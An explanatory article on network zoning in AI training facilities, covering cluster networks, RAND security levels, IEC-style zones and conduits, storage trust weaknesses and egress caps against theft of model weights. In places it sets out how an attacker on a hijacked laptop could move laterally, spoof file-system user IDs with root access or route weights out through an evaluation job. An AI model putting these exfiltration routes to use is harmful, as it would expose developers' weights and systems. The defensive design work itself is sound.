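# Network zoning in AI facilities: separating training, storage, management and corporate environments

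## The networks inside an AI facility and what an attacker wants from them

Network zoning divides a computer network into groups of systems with the same security requirements and controls the traffic between the groups. This is difficult in a facility that trains large AI models, because thousands of processors must exchange data at very high speed, and researchers, administrators and automated software all need access. The company that owns the facility also runs an ordinary office network, where staff read email and open attachments. An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop starts on the office network. How far the attacker gets depends on which networks the company has connected and whose credentials give access from one to the next.

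### The networks of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large set of servers that can work on a single job. Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster that customers own and run themselves, describes a typical layout with five networks (NVIDIA, 2025). One building block has eight racks of 72 GPUs, or 576 in all, and customers can combine blocks into clusters of 9,216 GPUs or more.

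The fastest network is NVLink, which joins the 72 GPUs inside a rack and gives each one 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. GPUs in different racks communicate over InfiniBand, a low-latency technology from supercomputing, at 400 gigabits per second per connection. Together, these links form the compute fabric, which carries traffic between training processes. People have little reason to access it except for maintenance.

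A storage network connects the servers to a shared file system that holds training data and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during or after training, often with the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume. Checkpoint files can run to terabytes, and training typically stops while the cluster writes one, so operators pay for fast storage. NVIDIA suggests a write speed of 20 to 62 gigabytes per second for one building block, and twice that for reading. Fast storage also lets an intruder with read access copy the files more quickly.

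Researchers mostly use the in-band management network. It carries their logins and home directories, traffic from server administration software, and the cluster's connections to outside services such as code repositories. Researchers also use it to submit jobs to Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers that pick the machines for each job and start the code on them. The schedulers and their programming interfaces form the orchestration control plane, which determines what code runs where.

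The out-of-band management network is slow, at about one gigabit per second, but gives extensive control over the servers. It connects to their baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers on the servers' boards that can control a server even when it is switched off. Administrators use the network to turn machines on and off, repair them and reinstall their software without relying on the operating system. NVIDIA sees no need for ordinary users to have direct access to this network.

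Published designs divide the facility differently. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for companies that rent out GPUs, describes four networks, with storage and general traffic sharing one. An August 2026 Cisco design also combines storage and general traffic, and it lists a separate out-of-band network. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) sorts machines by function into access, management, computing and storage zones. Networks that have separate names on a diagram can still share hardware. In the SuperPOD design, the storage and in-band networks share Ethernet switches, and the out-of-band traffic joins the same switches one layer up. There, configuration keeps the three networks separate, and an error in it could connect them.

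The corporate network is outside all of this and includes laptops, email, chat and business software. Nearly everyone in the company uses it, including people who never run training jobs.

### What is worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are the most concentrated form of what the company has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), is the starting point for most later discussion of AI security. It bases its case on the gap between the cost of reproducing a model and the cost of running a stolen one. Reproducing a model takes data, methods and computing power, and the computing power for GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running a stolen model cost less than a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024 prices, and the thief can run it without restrictions or monitoring.

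Model weights are large, which helps the defender. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter. However, RAND warns that models still perform decently with weights rounded to 4 bits, which would reduce this one to 500 gigabytes, small enough for a pocket-sized drive. Long training runs also leave behind many checkpoints, each with a full set of weights, and researchers copy weights to other servers for experiments. RAND lists stealing a less secure copy as one route to theft, and protecting the original does not prevent it.

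Training code and the model's architecture are far smaller, and many more engineers need them. Research ideas are even harder to confine because they also sit in documents, messages and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). In written testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed algorithmic secrets, models, training data and hardware as property that Chinese companies could acquire through intrusions and insiders. Some of what an attacker wants is therefore already on the corporate network, where isolating the cluster does not protect it.

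Attackers want credentials, such as passwords, cryptographic keys and login tokens, only as a means of getting from one machine to the next.

### From one laptop to the rest of the network

Attackers have several common ways to take over a laptop, including phishing and malicious software packages. A phishing message persuades an employee to open a harmful file or type a password into a fake page. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which a targeted phishing campaign gave attackers trade secrets from Google and other American companies. Researchers who write code often install open-source packages, and a malicious package can run code with the researcher's own permissions. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, suspended new registrations in March 2024 because of such an attack.

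An attacker can bypass the login by stealing an employee's session. After an employee signs in, the website stores a token in the browser so that they don't have to sign in again on every page. Malware can copy this token, and the attacker can then use it from another computer, often without the password or the second factor. RAND recommends that employees confirm sensitive actions with a hardware key if more than about a minute has passed since they last did so. This limits how long a stolen token is useful, but an attacker who still controls the laptop can wait for the employee to touch the key. Attackers can also sometimes get in through outdated software. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the vendor had fixed it.

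An attacker who compromises an employee's laptop seldom wants the laptop itself. When RAND scores attacks, it does not count running code on a random company device with no useful permissions as a success unless the device brings the attacker closer to the weights. Moving from the first compromised machine to others is called lateral movement. The attacker searches the laptop for saved passwords, keys and tokens, finds out which other machines respond to it, logs in to one of them with the stolen credentials, and repeats the search there. If one of those machines holds an administrator's credentials, the attacker can gain broader permissions as well as access to more machines. Much of this looks like normal work in the logs because the attacker is using a real employee's account. Zoning mainly affects this cycle by limiting how many machines respond to the attacker.

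### Five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights and had experts judge how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class, with each level including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Advice on storing weights |
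|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypt them and keep them on company systems |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep them on servers, never on laptops, and track the copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Use a few central locations and dedicated machines, with no direct read access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Use a physically separate setup with hardware limits on outgoing data |
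| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, or a tamperproof device that cannot output the weights |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for defending against a hijacked laptop. SL3 covers insiders, which SL2 does not, and RAND observes that the same measures reduce the risk from outsiders who have got into an employee's device. That makes sense, since both kinds of attacker reach the cluster through the employee's account.

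At SL3, even authorized users may not read the weights directly. They may instead use a reviewed interface that returns only the model's outputs, work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, or run any code in an environment that limits how much data comes out. RAND concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software meets none of these conditions.

RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year to about 1 percent of the weights' size, and proposes a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts as one way to do this. It also advises defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, because a compressed or partial copy may be dangerous enough. The trillion-parameter model's two terabytes then count as 200 gigabytes, which a thief would need almost 17 years to take through one hijacked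 account but only four months through all 50. The combined quotas come to 600 gigabytes a year, thirty times the 1 percent ceiling. The quota therefore protects well against an attacker with one laptop but poorly against one who has moved laterally through the research team. SL4 closes much of this gap with a hardware-enforced cap on the total across all connections, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

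The experts disagreed about the higher security levels. Some called output limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate work. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 would be enough against every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the top state operations.

Companies have since used the levels more as shared terms than as instructions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals of each level but not the specific measures, and adds a "Security Level 2+" with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace whole teams of AI researchers, provided the entire field does the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise recommends roughly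 SL4 to the industry for models that could automate top-tier research or substitute for scarce weapons expertise, but the company does not promise to reach that level unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that a developer bound by commitments its rivals ignore might fall behind. There is little public evidence about current practice. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3, but this is one commentator's estimate, not an audit.

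Views on the top level, SL5, have shifted further. In 2024 RAND judged it impossible for the time being. Nevo, the lead author, has since proposed a national program to reach it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), and a draft standard is in circulation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. This claim applies to inference, the running of finished models, with fixed software and very limited connectivity, and does not extend to training clusters, where researchers change the code every day. RAND's advice for ordinary organizations has stayed simple. The general checklist in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) again tells operators to keep weights off local devices, isolate their storage and segment the systems that process them.

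### One laptop in an undivided facility

The example from here on is an imaginary facility where a company trains the trillion-parameter model. An attacker has just taken over the laptop of a researcher who works on that model. The facility has six zones, but nothing separates them yet.

| Zone | What it holds | What the attacker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Laptops, email, chat, business software | Research ideas and colleagues' credentials |
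| Access | Login, desktop, notebook and transfer machines | A place to work inside the cluster under the researcher's name |
| Compute | Accelerator servers and the compute fabric | Running jobs, with weights in memory |
| Storage | Training data and checkpoints | Complete copies of the model |
| Management | Administration servers and the orchestration control plane | The power to run code on any server |
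| Out-of-band | BMCs and the network that leads to them | Control of servers beneath their operating systems |

The laptop can now send traffic to almost every machine in the building. It lacks the hardware to connect directly to NVLink or InfiniBand, but an attacker who starts a job on a compute server can use that server's connections. Although most machines still require a login, this does little to protect the storage zone, because the researcher's job involves reading checkpoints. The attacker can use the researcher's credentials to read them without lateral movement.

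Copying the full two terabytes over a one-gigabit office connection takes about four and a half hours, and the 4-bit version takes a little over an hour. NVIDIA recommends linking a SuperPOD to the customer's own network with at least two connections of 100 gigabits per second, which could in principle carry the 4-bit version in 20 seconds. The out-of-band zone is harder to get into because a researcher has no account there. The attacker has to find an unpatched controller, a password nobody changed, or an administrator's machine that the laptop can reach.

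Few companies would build a facility this way on purpose, but some of the connections come with the equipment. In the SuperPOD design, the cluster announces routes to its in-band, out-of-band and building-management networks to the customer's routers, so the customer's firewalls must control which laptops can reach those networks. NVIDIA also notes that customers often keep the cluster's home directories on file servers they already own. Researchers tend to leave scripts and login keys in those directories, so an old office file server may give an attacker a way into the cluster before it appears on the network plan.

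## Zones, conduits and the argument for separating them

Factories and power plants had to solve a similar problem before AI companies did. They run machinery over control networks, and a virus on the office network must not be able to stop a turbine. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part 3-2 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62443 series of standards, sets out an established method for dividing such networks into zones and conduits.

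IEC defines a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk or other criteria, such as function, location or who needs access. The assets in a zone have the same security requirements. A conduit is a "logical grouping of communication channels" that connects two or more zones and whose channels share security requirements. A channel is a single link, such as one researcher's encrypted login to the cluster, and the conduit comprises all those logins and the rules for them. Every asset in the system must belong to a zone or a conduit, so a machine that fits into neither means the plan has a gap.

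### From a list of assets to a set of rules

The method starts with an inventory. Designers mark the system's boundary and every entry point, and list what is inside. If researchers' home directories are on an old office file server, that server belongs on the list too.

Next, designers estimate how much harm the compromise of each asset would do and group the assets accordingly. In IEC's process, this estimate comes before drawing boundaries. IEC also names five kinds of equipment to keep apart from the rest: business systems, safety systems, devices that connect only temporarily, wireless devices, and devices that connect through outside networks. A researcher's laptop can fall into four of these categories at once. Differences in potential harm can also justify separating assets on the same machines. The example facility's storage zone holds both training data and checkpoints, and if the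 training data is mostly public text, the company could reasonably give the checkpoints their own zone.

Designers then assign each zone and conduit a target security level. If the initial risk estimate exceeds what the company will tolerate, they study the zone in detail. They estimate the risk without protection, set the target, account for existing protection, and add measures until the remaining risk is tolerable. Unlike RAND's levels, which are based on classes of attacker, an IEC level is a measure of confidence that one zone or conduit is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended. A facility can therefore set a high target for storage and a lower one for email.

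The conduits come last. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) for operators of industrial equipment. The guide recommends mapping the data flows that the work requires and permitting only those. A useful conduit specification covers which zone opens the connection, which software and accounts may use it, how much data may pass, and what the firewall records. Under IEC's method, the system's owner must then approve the result.

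### What counts as a boundary

Network engineers already divide networks into subnets, which are ranges of network addresses, and virtual local area networks (VLANs), which use labels on traffic to let one switch act as several. Either can mark the edge of a zone, but neither protects much if a router forwards everything from one side to the other. A zone also needs something at its edge that blocks all traffic except through the approved conduits. ISA, an industrial engineering society that helped develop the IEC standard, describes manufacturers who separate office and factory only with VLANs or subnet masks and believe that this is enough.

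A tenant's partition is the share of a cluster that one customer or team may use. It keeps tenants away from each other's work, but a single partition can contain login machines, servers and checkpoints together. An attacker with a stolen employee account is already inside the partition.

Boundaries between zones can be physical or logical. Physically separated zones have their own cables and switches, so a wrong setting can't connect them. Logical separation relies on the configuration of shared equipment, as with the storage and in-band networks in NVIDIA's SuperPOD. It costs less and is easier for administrators to change, but it is also easier for attackers to change. NIST notes that safety considerations may require physical separation in a factory. A similar argument supports physically separating an AI facility's out-of-band network, because one mistake there could expose every server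 and because slow, inexpensive switches are good enough for it.

### Which way the traffic flows

Industrial operators often arrange their zones in a hierarchy called the Purdue model. Level 0 is the physical process, with its pumps and sensors, Levels 1 to 3 contain the systems that control it, and Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. NIST recommends that firewalls permit connections only between neighboring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 can't directly contact a controller at Level 1. Operators can also put a buffer called a demilitarized zone between office and factory, so that the two sides can exchange data without connecting to each other, and the access zone is the equivalent buffer in an AI facility.

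Firewall rules usually specify which side may open a connection. The direction matters because a machine that accepts connections from a zone is exposed to any attacker there, who can guess passwords or exploit a flaw in the software that accepts them. Servers that send their logs to a collector, for example, don't need to accept connections from it. Once a connection is open, however, data normally flows both ways. A checkpoint can travel back through a login session opened from a researcher's laptop, and malware in the cluster can connect to an attacker's server and receive commands in the replies. NIST observes that operators vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

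A data diode is stricter still because it lets data through in only one direction, so the receiving side can't reply. NIST gives the example of a diode between Levels 2 and 3 that protects the machinery from an attack on the levels above. It lets readings out but blocks incoming commands. An AI company that fears theft needs the diode to face the other way, letting training data in and nothing out. Researchers couldn't work like that for long because they need to see their results, so most conduits around a training cluster have to carry data both ways, with limits.

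### Four zones for supercomputers

Supercomputers resemble AI clusters more closely than factories do. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024, NIST Special Publication 800-223) divides them into four zones, for access, computing, storage and management. Only the access zone connects to outside networks, and the organization's own office network counts as outside.

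Users can submit jobs to the scheduler only from machines within the perimeter. Administrators enter the management zone through a bastion host (a hardened gateway machine) or through a virtual private network with a separate login. Machines outside the perimeter should not mount the cluster's file systems, because the file systems largely rely on the machines that mount them to enforce permissions.

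The four zones are not fully independent. Guo and colleagues concede that operators can't effectively separate administrative privileges on storage from those on the servers it supports. In some configurations, full control of one compute server may amount to full control of every system in the cluster.

In May 2026, a year after the draft, NIST published the final version of its overlay of controls for these zones, Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the moderate baseline, the middle of NIST's three standard sets of controls, and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers. In the draft, Guo and colleagues specified that privileges in one zone must not automatically carry over to another. Users may log in only to the compute servers the scheduler has assigned them, and the administrators' path to the management zone should not overlap with the users' path.

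The draft also relaxed some controls for speed and convenience. It let a user who had logged in with a second factor move between machines under the same identity without presenting that factor again. It also allowed unencrypted traffic inside the cluster where encryption was impractical. Both allowances help an attacker who has hijacked a session.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft whose comment period ended in September 2026, applies the same four zones to AI data centers and concludes that the field lacks established standards and best practices. Guo and Tomlinson expect the access zone to face more attacks than in a supercomputer, since it also receives requests to the models and exchanges data with outside systems. They connect the BMCs to the management zone through out-of-band networks. The example facility adds a zone for those networks and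 a corporate zone, for a total of six.

### Where the factory comparison breaks down

The industrial model suits the parts of an AI facility that rarely change. Storage servers, schedulers and BMCs run known software and communicate with known systems, much like factory controllers. The draft overlay makes use of this by keeping users' activity in the access and computing zones, away from storage and management. The building's power and cooling controls are themselves industrial systems.

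The model works less well where researchers do their experiments. NIST points out that factory traffic is predictable, which helps operators notice anomalies, and that factories change so little that operators can allow only approved programs to run. Researchers regularly modify and rebuild their software, which also depends on code written by others. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining package with 150 dependencies. A list of approved programs would soon be out of date, and operators might not be able to tell whether a job that reads an unusual set of checkpoints is an experiment or a theft.

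Speed is another difference. Firewalls that inspect every packet slow down large transfers, so the draft overlay suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while letting the original through, which may detect a theft but doesn't block it.

The conduit from the access zone to the scheduler is the hardest to restrict, because its purpose is to deliver arbitrary code. A factory could limit the equivalent path to a few commands. An AI company can check who submitted a job and how many servers it requests, but it can't reliably tell whether the code is harmless.

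### The flow table for the example facility

Each of the six zones could open connections to the five others, which makes thirty directed pairs. Nearly all of these pairs were open in the undivided facility, but a reasonable design permits eleven. Each row in this table shows the zone that opens the connection.

| From / to | Corporate | Access | Compute | Storage | Management | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
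| **Corporate** | – | Logins, file transfers | No | No | No | No |
| **Access** | No | – | Sessions on assigned servers | Files | Job requests, administrators' logins, basic services | No |
| **Compute** | No | No | – | Training data, checkpoints | Basic services | No |
| **Storage** | No | No | No | – | Basic services | No |
| **Management** | No | Configuration | Configuration, starting jobs | Configuration | – | Power, repair, reinstallation |
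| **Out-of-band** | No | No | No | No | No | – |

Basic services include looking up names, setting clocks and checking identities. Job requests and administrators' logins have the same origin and destination but use separate conduits, as the draft overlay advises. In this design, only the transfer machines in the access zone may connect to the internet, which is outside the six zones, and they may connect only to addresses on an approved list.

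Ten of the thirty pairs involve the corporate zone, and only one of those is open, which lets laptops connect to the access zone. Nothing in the cluster can open a connection to a laptop.

An attacker in the corporate zone can still reach every other zone. Reaching the access zone takes one step, reaching compute, storage or management takes two, and reaching the out-of-band zone takes three. Unlike in the undivided facility, each step goes through a conduit where the company can block it. How much protection this gives depends on what the conduits actually block.

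### The argument for zoning

The case for this design has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker starts in the corporate zone.
2. Every path from there to a protected zone is a known conduit.
3. Each conduit carries only what it was built for.
4. Credentials found in the corporate zone give no administrative power beyond it.

Therefore, the attacker gains at most the victim's own authority.

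The first premise leaves out attackers who start elsewhere. Researchers install outside software on cluster machines as well as laptops, and a malicious package can put an attacker directly in the access or compute zone. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on the machine-learning framework PyTorch that used a malicious dependency called torchtriton.

Unknown paths are a problem for the second premise. A bridge is a system, account or tool that links two zones in a way the design did not intend or control. A file server shared by the office and the cluster can be a bridge, and so can a misconfigured VLAN.

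The job conduit is supposed to carry arbitrary code, so malicious code doesn't by itself violate premise 3. Read strictly, the premise also requires the code to run with no more than the submitter's permissions, which depends on the machines at the other end of the conduit. According to Guo and colleagues, file permissions and the operating system are often all that separates one user from another. An attacker whose code defeats these protections gains more authority than the victim had.

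The fourth premise is false if an administrator runs the cluster from the laptop they use for email, or pastes a cluster password into a chat message.

Firewalls between zones don't prevent movement inside a zone, as NIST acknowledges. An attacker can go from laptop to laptop in the corporate zone, collect accounts, and then do anything the victims are together authorized to do. Dividing the corporate zone into smaller ones would make this harder.

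### A researcher who may read the weights

Limiting the attacker to the victim's authority does little to protect the weights if the victim is allowed to read them, as in the example. The attacker logs in to the access zone from the laptop, requests the files from storage, and sends them back over the same connection. If the transfer conduit has no limit on volume, the attacker can copy out the model in an afternoon even when all four premises hold.

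Zoning helps here mainly by reducing the number of exits. All data leaving the cluster has to pass through the access zone, where the company can measure it. Under RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month, the theft would take years. An undivided network has no single place to enforce such a quota. Guo and Tomlinson also mention gateways that limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data as an option for high-security AI data centers.

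The company can also reduce the researcher's authority. If researchers can run approved programs on the weights but can't copy the files, the weights are much better protected, because an attacker who takes over a researcher's access inherits the same limits. RAND requires something like this from SL3 on.

Quotas on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage, because an attacker with the researcher's permissions can overwrite any checkpoint the researcher can. Guo and colleagues warn that supercomputer operators often don't back up users' data by default, and they suggest read-only storage as one protection against accidental deletion. Making finished checkpoints read-only would also stop an attacker who has only the researcher's permissions from overwriting them.

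### Research ideas in documents and chat

Many research ideas are already in the zone where the attacker starts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including better ways to train a model, refine it afterwards and run it. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model right away, while a stolen training method can be used for several generations of models if the thief has the computing power and engineers to apply it.

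Limits on data volume don't stop ideas from leaking. One gigabyte can hold several hundred thousand pages of plain text, and some of the most valuable insights fit in far less than a page. Participants in the workshop behind the report said that an idea like the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, which means restricting each insight to the people and systems that need it. For the example company, this could mean separate zones for sensitive projects, each with its own documents and chat. IEC's method also supports this, since it groups assets by the harm their compromise would cause, and an unpublished training method may be worth as much as a checkpoint. An attacker on one researcher's laptop would then find only the ideas from that person's projects.

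The report has five security levels for insights, which build on RAND's levels for weights. A company that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights might aim for level 4 for them and only level 2 for its insights. Level 3 adds network segmentation, formal data classification and programs against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security for insights to conflict with productivity more than security for weights does, because it restricts conversations and documents that people use all day.

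Much of the remaining risk does not involve networks. The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights, and its twenty experts considered human intelligence operations and weaknesses in personnel and procedures highly feasible for every class of attacker. These are judgments, not counts of actual thefts, but they are plausible because a researcher can give away an idea at a conference without using a computer.

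## Compute fabrics and checkpoint storage

The boundary between compute and storage is the hardest one to enforce in the example facility. A training job reads data the whole time it runs, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and reloads the latest one when a server fails. A firewall that inspected all this traffic would leave expensive GPUs idle. The file systems that are fast enough for the GPUs also rely on the machines that use them for most access control.

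### Why storage servers trust compute servers

A parallel file system spreads its files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Each compute server runs its client software, usually inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Mounting the file system on a server makes its files appear there in ordinary folders.

When a researcher's program opens a checkpoint, the kernel typically attaches the researcher's user ID to the request, and the storage servers accept that ID without proof. This works as long as the company controls every client. An attacker with root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, can attach any ID and read any user's files. Some file systems refuse requests from root itself, but root can switch to a researcher's account first.

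Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount a file system has complete control of the data on it. The machine can also forge traffic on the high-speed network and possibly gain privileges in other zones. An attacker with root on one server can use shared files to gain root on many. If an administrator's home directory is on the same file system, the attacker can add a command to the administrator's login script, and the command runs on the next machine the administrator logs in to.

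The compute fabric has a similar weakness. To save time, its servers use remote direct memory access, which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other's kernel, and so bypasses the kernel's security features. A company should therefore assume that an attacker with root on one compute server can read everything that server can mount, and perhaps more.

Encrypting stored files gives only limited protection. If the storage system encrypts everything with the same keys, a thief who steals the disks can't read them, but any machine that mounts the files still receives them decrypted. Guo and colleagues prefer separate keys for each user or group, which prevent even a storage administrator from reading the data. The server that runs a job still needs the job's key, so an attacker with root access to that server can read the project's files while the job is running.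 The attacker can't read other projects' files unless their jobs use the same server.

### Rules for the boundary

Since the file system has no protection against its own clients, the company should allow exceptions to the rule against outside mounts only if the file system reliably authenticates each user. Indirect mounts are easy to overlook. Some supercomputer sites share cluster storage through ordinary office protocols, so it appears as a folder on the user's own computer. Researchers like this, but it would let the attacker in the example copy checkpoints by dragging them to another folder.

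Files should instead pass through dedicated transfer machines in the access zone. Scientific sites build these for speed, often with a design called the Science DMZ, which replaces the inspecting firewall with simpler filters on a separate network segment. An AI company needs speed mainly for imports, because training data is large and most of the results it sends out are small. With separate machines for import and export, the company can keep the import side fast and put a strict limit on the export side. It could also put a data diode on the import path, since results would leave by another route.

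Sites often make exceptions for software downloads. Guo and colleagues write that some install a web proxy or address translation so that machines on private networks can fetch new versions, but caution that both can be security risks. Each gives a compute server a path to the internet. The import machine can instead fetch the packages and keep copies inside the cluster.

Different kinds of data also need different stores. Supercomputer operators separate storage by how long files stay there. The fast parallel file system is a scratch space, and some sites delete files from it once they reach a certain age. Users who want to keep their results copy them to campaign storage, which holds data for years, or to an archive, which holds it for decades. At an AI company, each checkpoint forgotten in campaign storage is another complete model that an attacker could steal. The example company would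 do better with one store for datasets, one for checkpoints, one for released weights and one for researchers' working files and results, each with its own permissions and deletion date.

The fabric should use private addresses and have no router connecting it to any other network, including the office network. Even then, an attacker with root on a compute server can relay traffic among the fabric, the storage network and the in-band network, because the server is attached to all three. Administrators should turn off forwarding on the servers and also block it at the switches, where an attacker with root on a compute server can't turn it back on.

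### From training to customers

A checkpoint crosses several of these boundaries. The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). Adam, a widely used optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), keeps two running averages for every parameter, and training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights as well. At four bytes per value, the averages and the copy add 12 TB, so a full checkpoint takes up 14 TB.

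| Step | Conduit | What it carries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | Compute to checkpoint store | Weights and optimizer's state | 14 TB |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint store to compute, read-only | Weights | 2 TB |
| Reporting | Results store to access zone | Scores and sample answers | Megabytes |
| Approval | Checkpoint store to release store | Weights of one version | 2 TB |
| Release | Release store to serving site, through an export machine | Encrypted weights | 2 TB |
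| Serving | Serving site to customers | Model outputs | Depends on use |

Saving is the most frequent checkpoint operation. At the write speeds NVIDIA suggests for one building block, saving 14 TB takes between 4 and 12 minutes. Some clusters write checkpoints to disks inside the compute servers and move them to the file system later, which shortens the pause in training but leaves temporary copies on many machines. Weights can also remain in GPU memory after a job ends. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs and rebooting servers between jobs, though this leaves less time for computation.

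Evaluation jobs test a checkpoint's abilities, often with software from outside the company. They need to read the weights but not the optimizer state, and they don't need to change either, so a read-only mount of a single checkpoint is enough. These jobs must also write results, so an attacker with a researcher's account can submit a job that copies the weights into the results store, then fetch them from a login machine. Keeping checkpoints and results in separate stores doesn't prevent this because the compute server has legitimate access to both. A size limit on each job's results would make the theft much slower, and allowing only approved evaluation programs to read the weights would block this method for anyone without root access.

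People should approve each version before it moves to the release store. Anthropic's general control for access to weights would suit this step. It requires an employee to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically. In the example facility, two employees could approve a release, and an automated job would then copy only that version. The job should also record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If the serving site computes a different hash on arrival, the weights changed in transit.

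The release conduit has to carry a complete model, so a limit on volume can't protect it. The company can instead restrict it to one export machine that can read the release store but not the checkpoint store, can connect only to the serving sites, and stays disconnected except during an approved release. The researcher's account has no role in releases, so the attacker on the laptop can't use the conduit without compromising the export machine or the people who approve releases.

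### How long a theft takes

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which take 16,000 seconds to copy at one gigabit per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours | 130 days | 3.5 years |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
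| Weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 46 days |

The top row shouldn't reassure defenders, because a thief can run the model, or train it further with a fresh optimizer, without the original optimizer's state. That state is mainly useful for resuming the original training run exactly where it stopped.

The table also shows why a speed limit between compute and storage is unworkable. At one megabit per second, saving a single checkpoint would take three and a half years. The limit has to apply where data leaves the cluster, so that it doesn't slow traffic between compute and storage.

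*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues for limiting the total amount of data that can leave a facility. Emails and source code are small enough to slip out unnoticed, but model weights are very large files, so a developer may be able to set a limit that allows normal work but is too low for someone to steal the weights.

The cap needs to be lower than a network engineer might guess. A connection of one megabit per second is slow, but it can carry 3.9 TB in a year, almost two full copies of the model. RAND's suggested ceiling of 1 percent of the weights' size per year comes to 20 gigabytes (GB), or about 5 kilobits per second on average, which is too slow for anyone to work over. A monthly quota like RAND's, but shared by the whole cluster, is more practical because researchers can send files at normal speed until it runs out. An attacker could exhaust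 the quota and stop everyone's work, but that would be hard to miss.

### Caps in practice and in the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Many of the company's more than 100 security measures followed established practice elsewhere, but it singled this one out as more specific to protecting weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

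According to the accompanying technical report, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems before it could set limits, and this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any company that builds a flow table like the one for the example facility would probably make similar discoveries. The report raises the possibility of eventually moving weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside ones.

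By February 2026, Anthropic described the controls more modestly, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and detectable. It said employees who monitor jobs for unusual bandwidth use could help catch an attempt. Technical controls also keep weights from being written to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, since a network cap is of little use if a job can save the file elsewhere. Anthropic designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers. They do not cover state groups with new attack methods or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

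*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on defending against the most capable state attackers, goes further. It places the weights, and all systems that need direct access to them, in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Hardware limits the speed of all data transfers out of an enclave, so the limit holds even if attackers have taken over the software inside undetected. Data too large to send within the limit must leave on encrypted physical media.

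Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results before they leave the enclave, to keep legitimate traffic under the cap. The enclave could send out totals instead of raw data, or remove a model's written reasoning and send only its final answer. Systems that need large amounts of data, such as interpretability tools, would move inside the enclave. The draft doesn't specify the speed limit, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attackers. This is a large gap because a model's compressed size matters as much as its size on disk.

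### How far a thief can compress a model

Ordinary lossless compression, which reproduces a file exactly, doesn't shrink model weights much. *Unweight*, a system from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, makes them up to 15 to 22 percent smaller. A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later.

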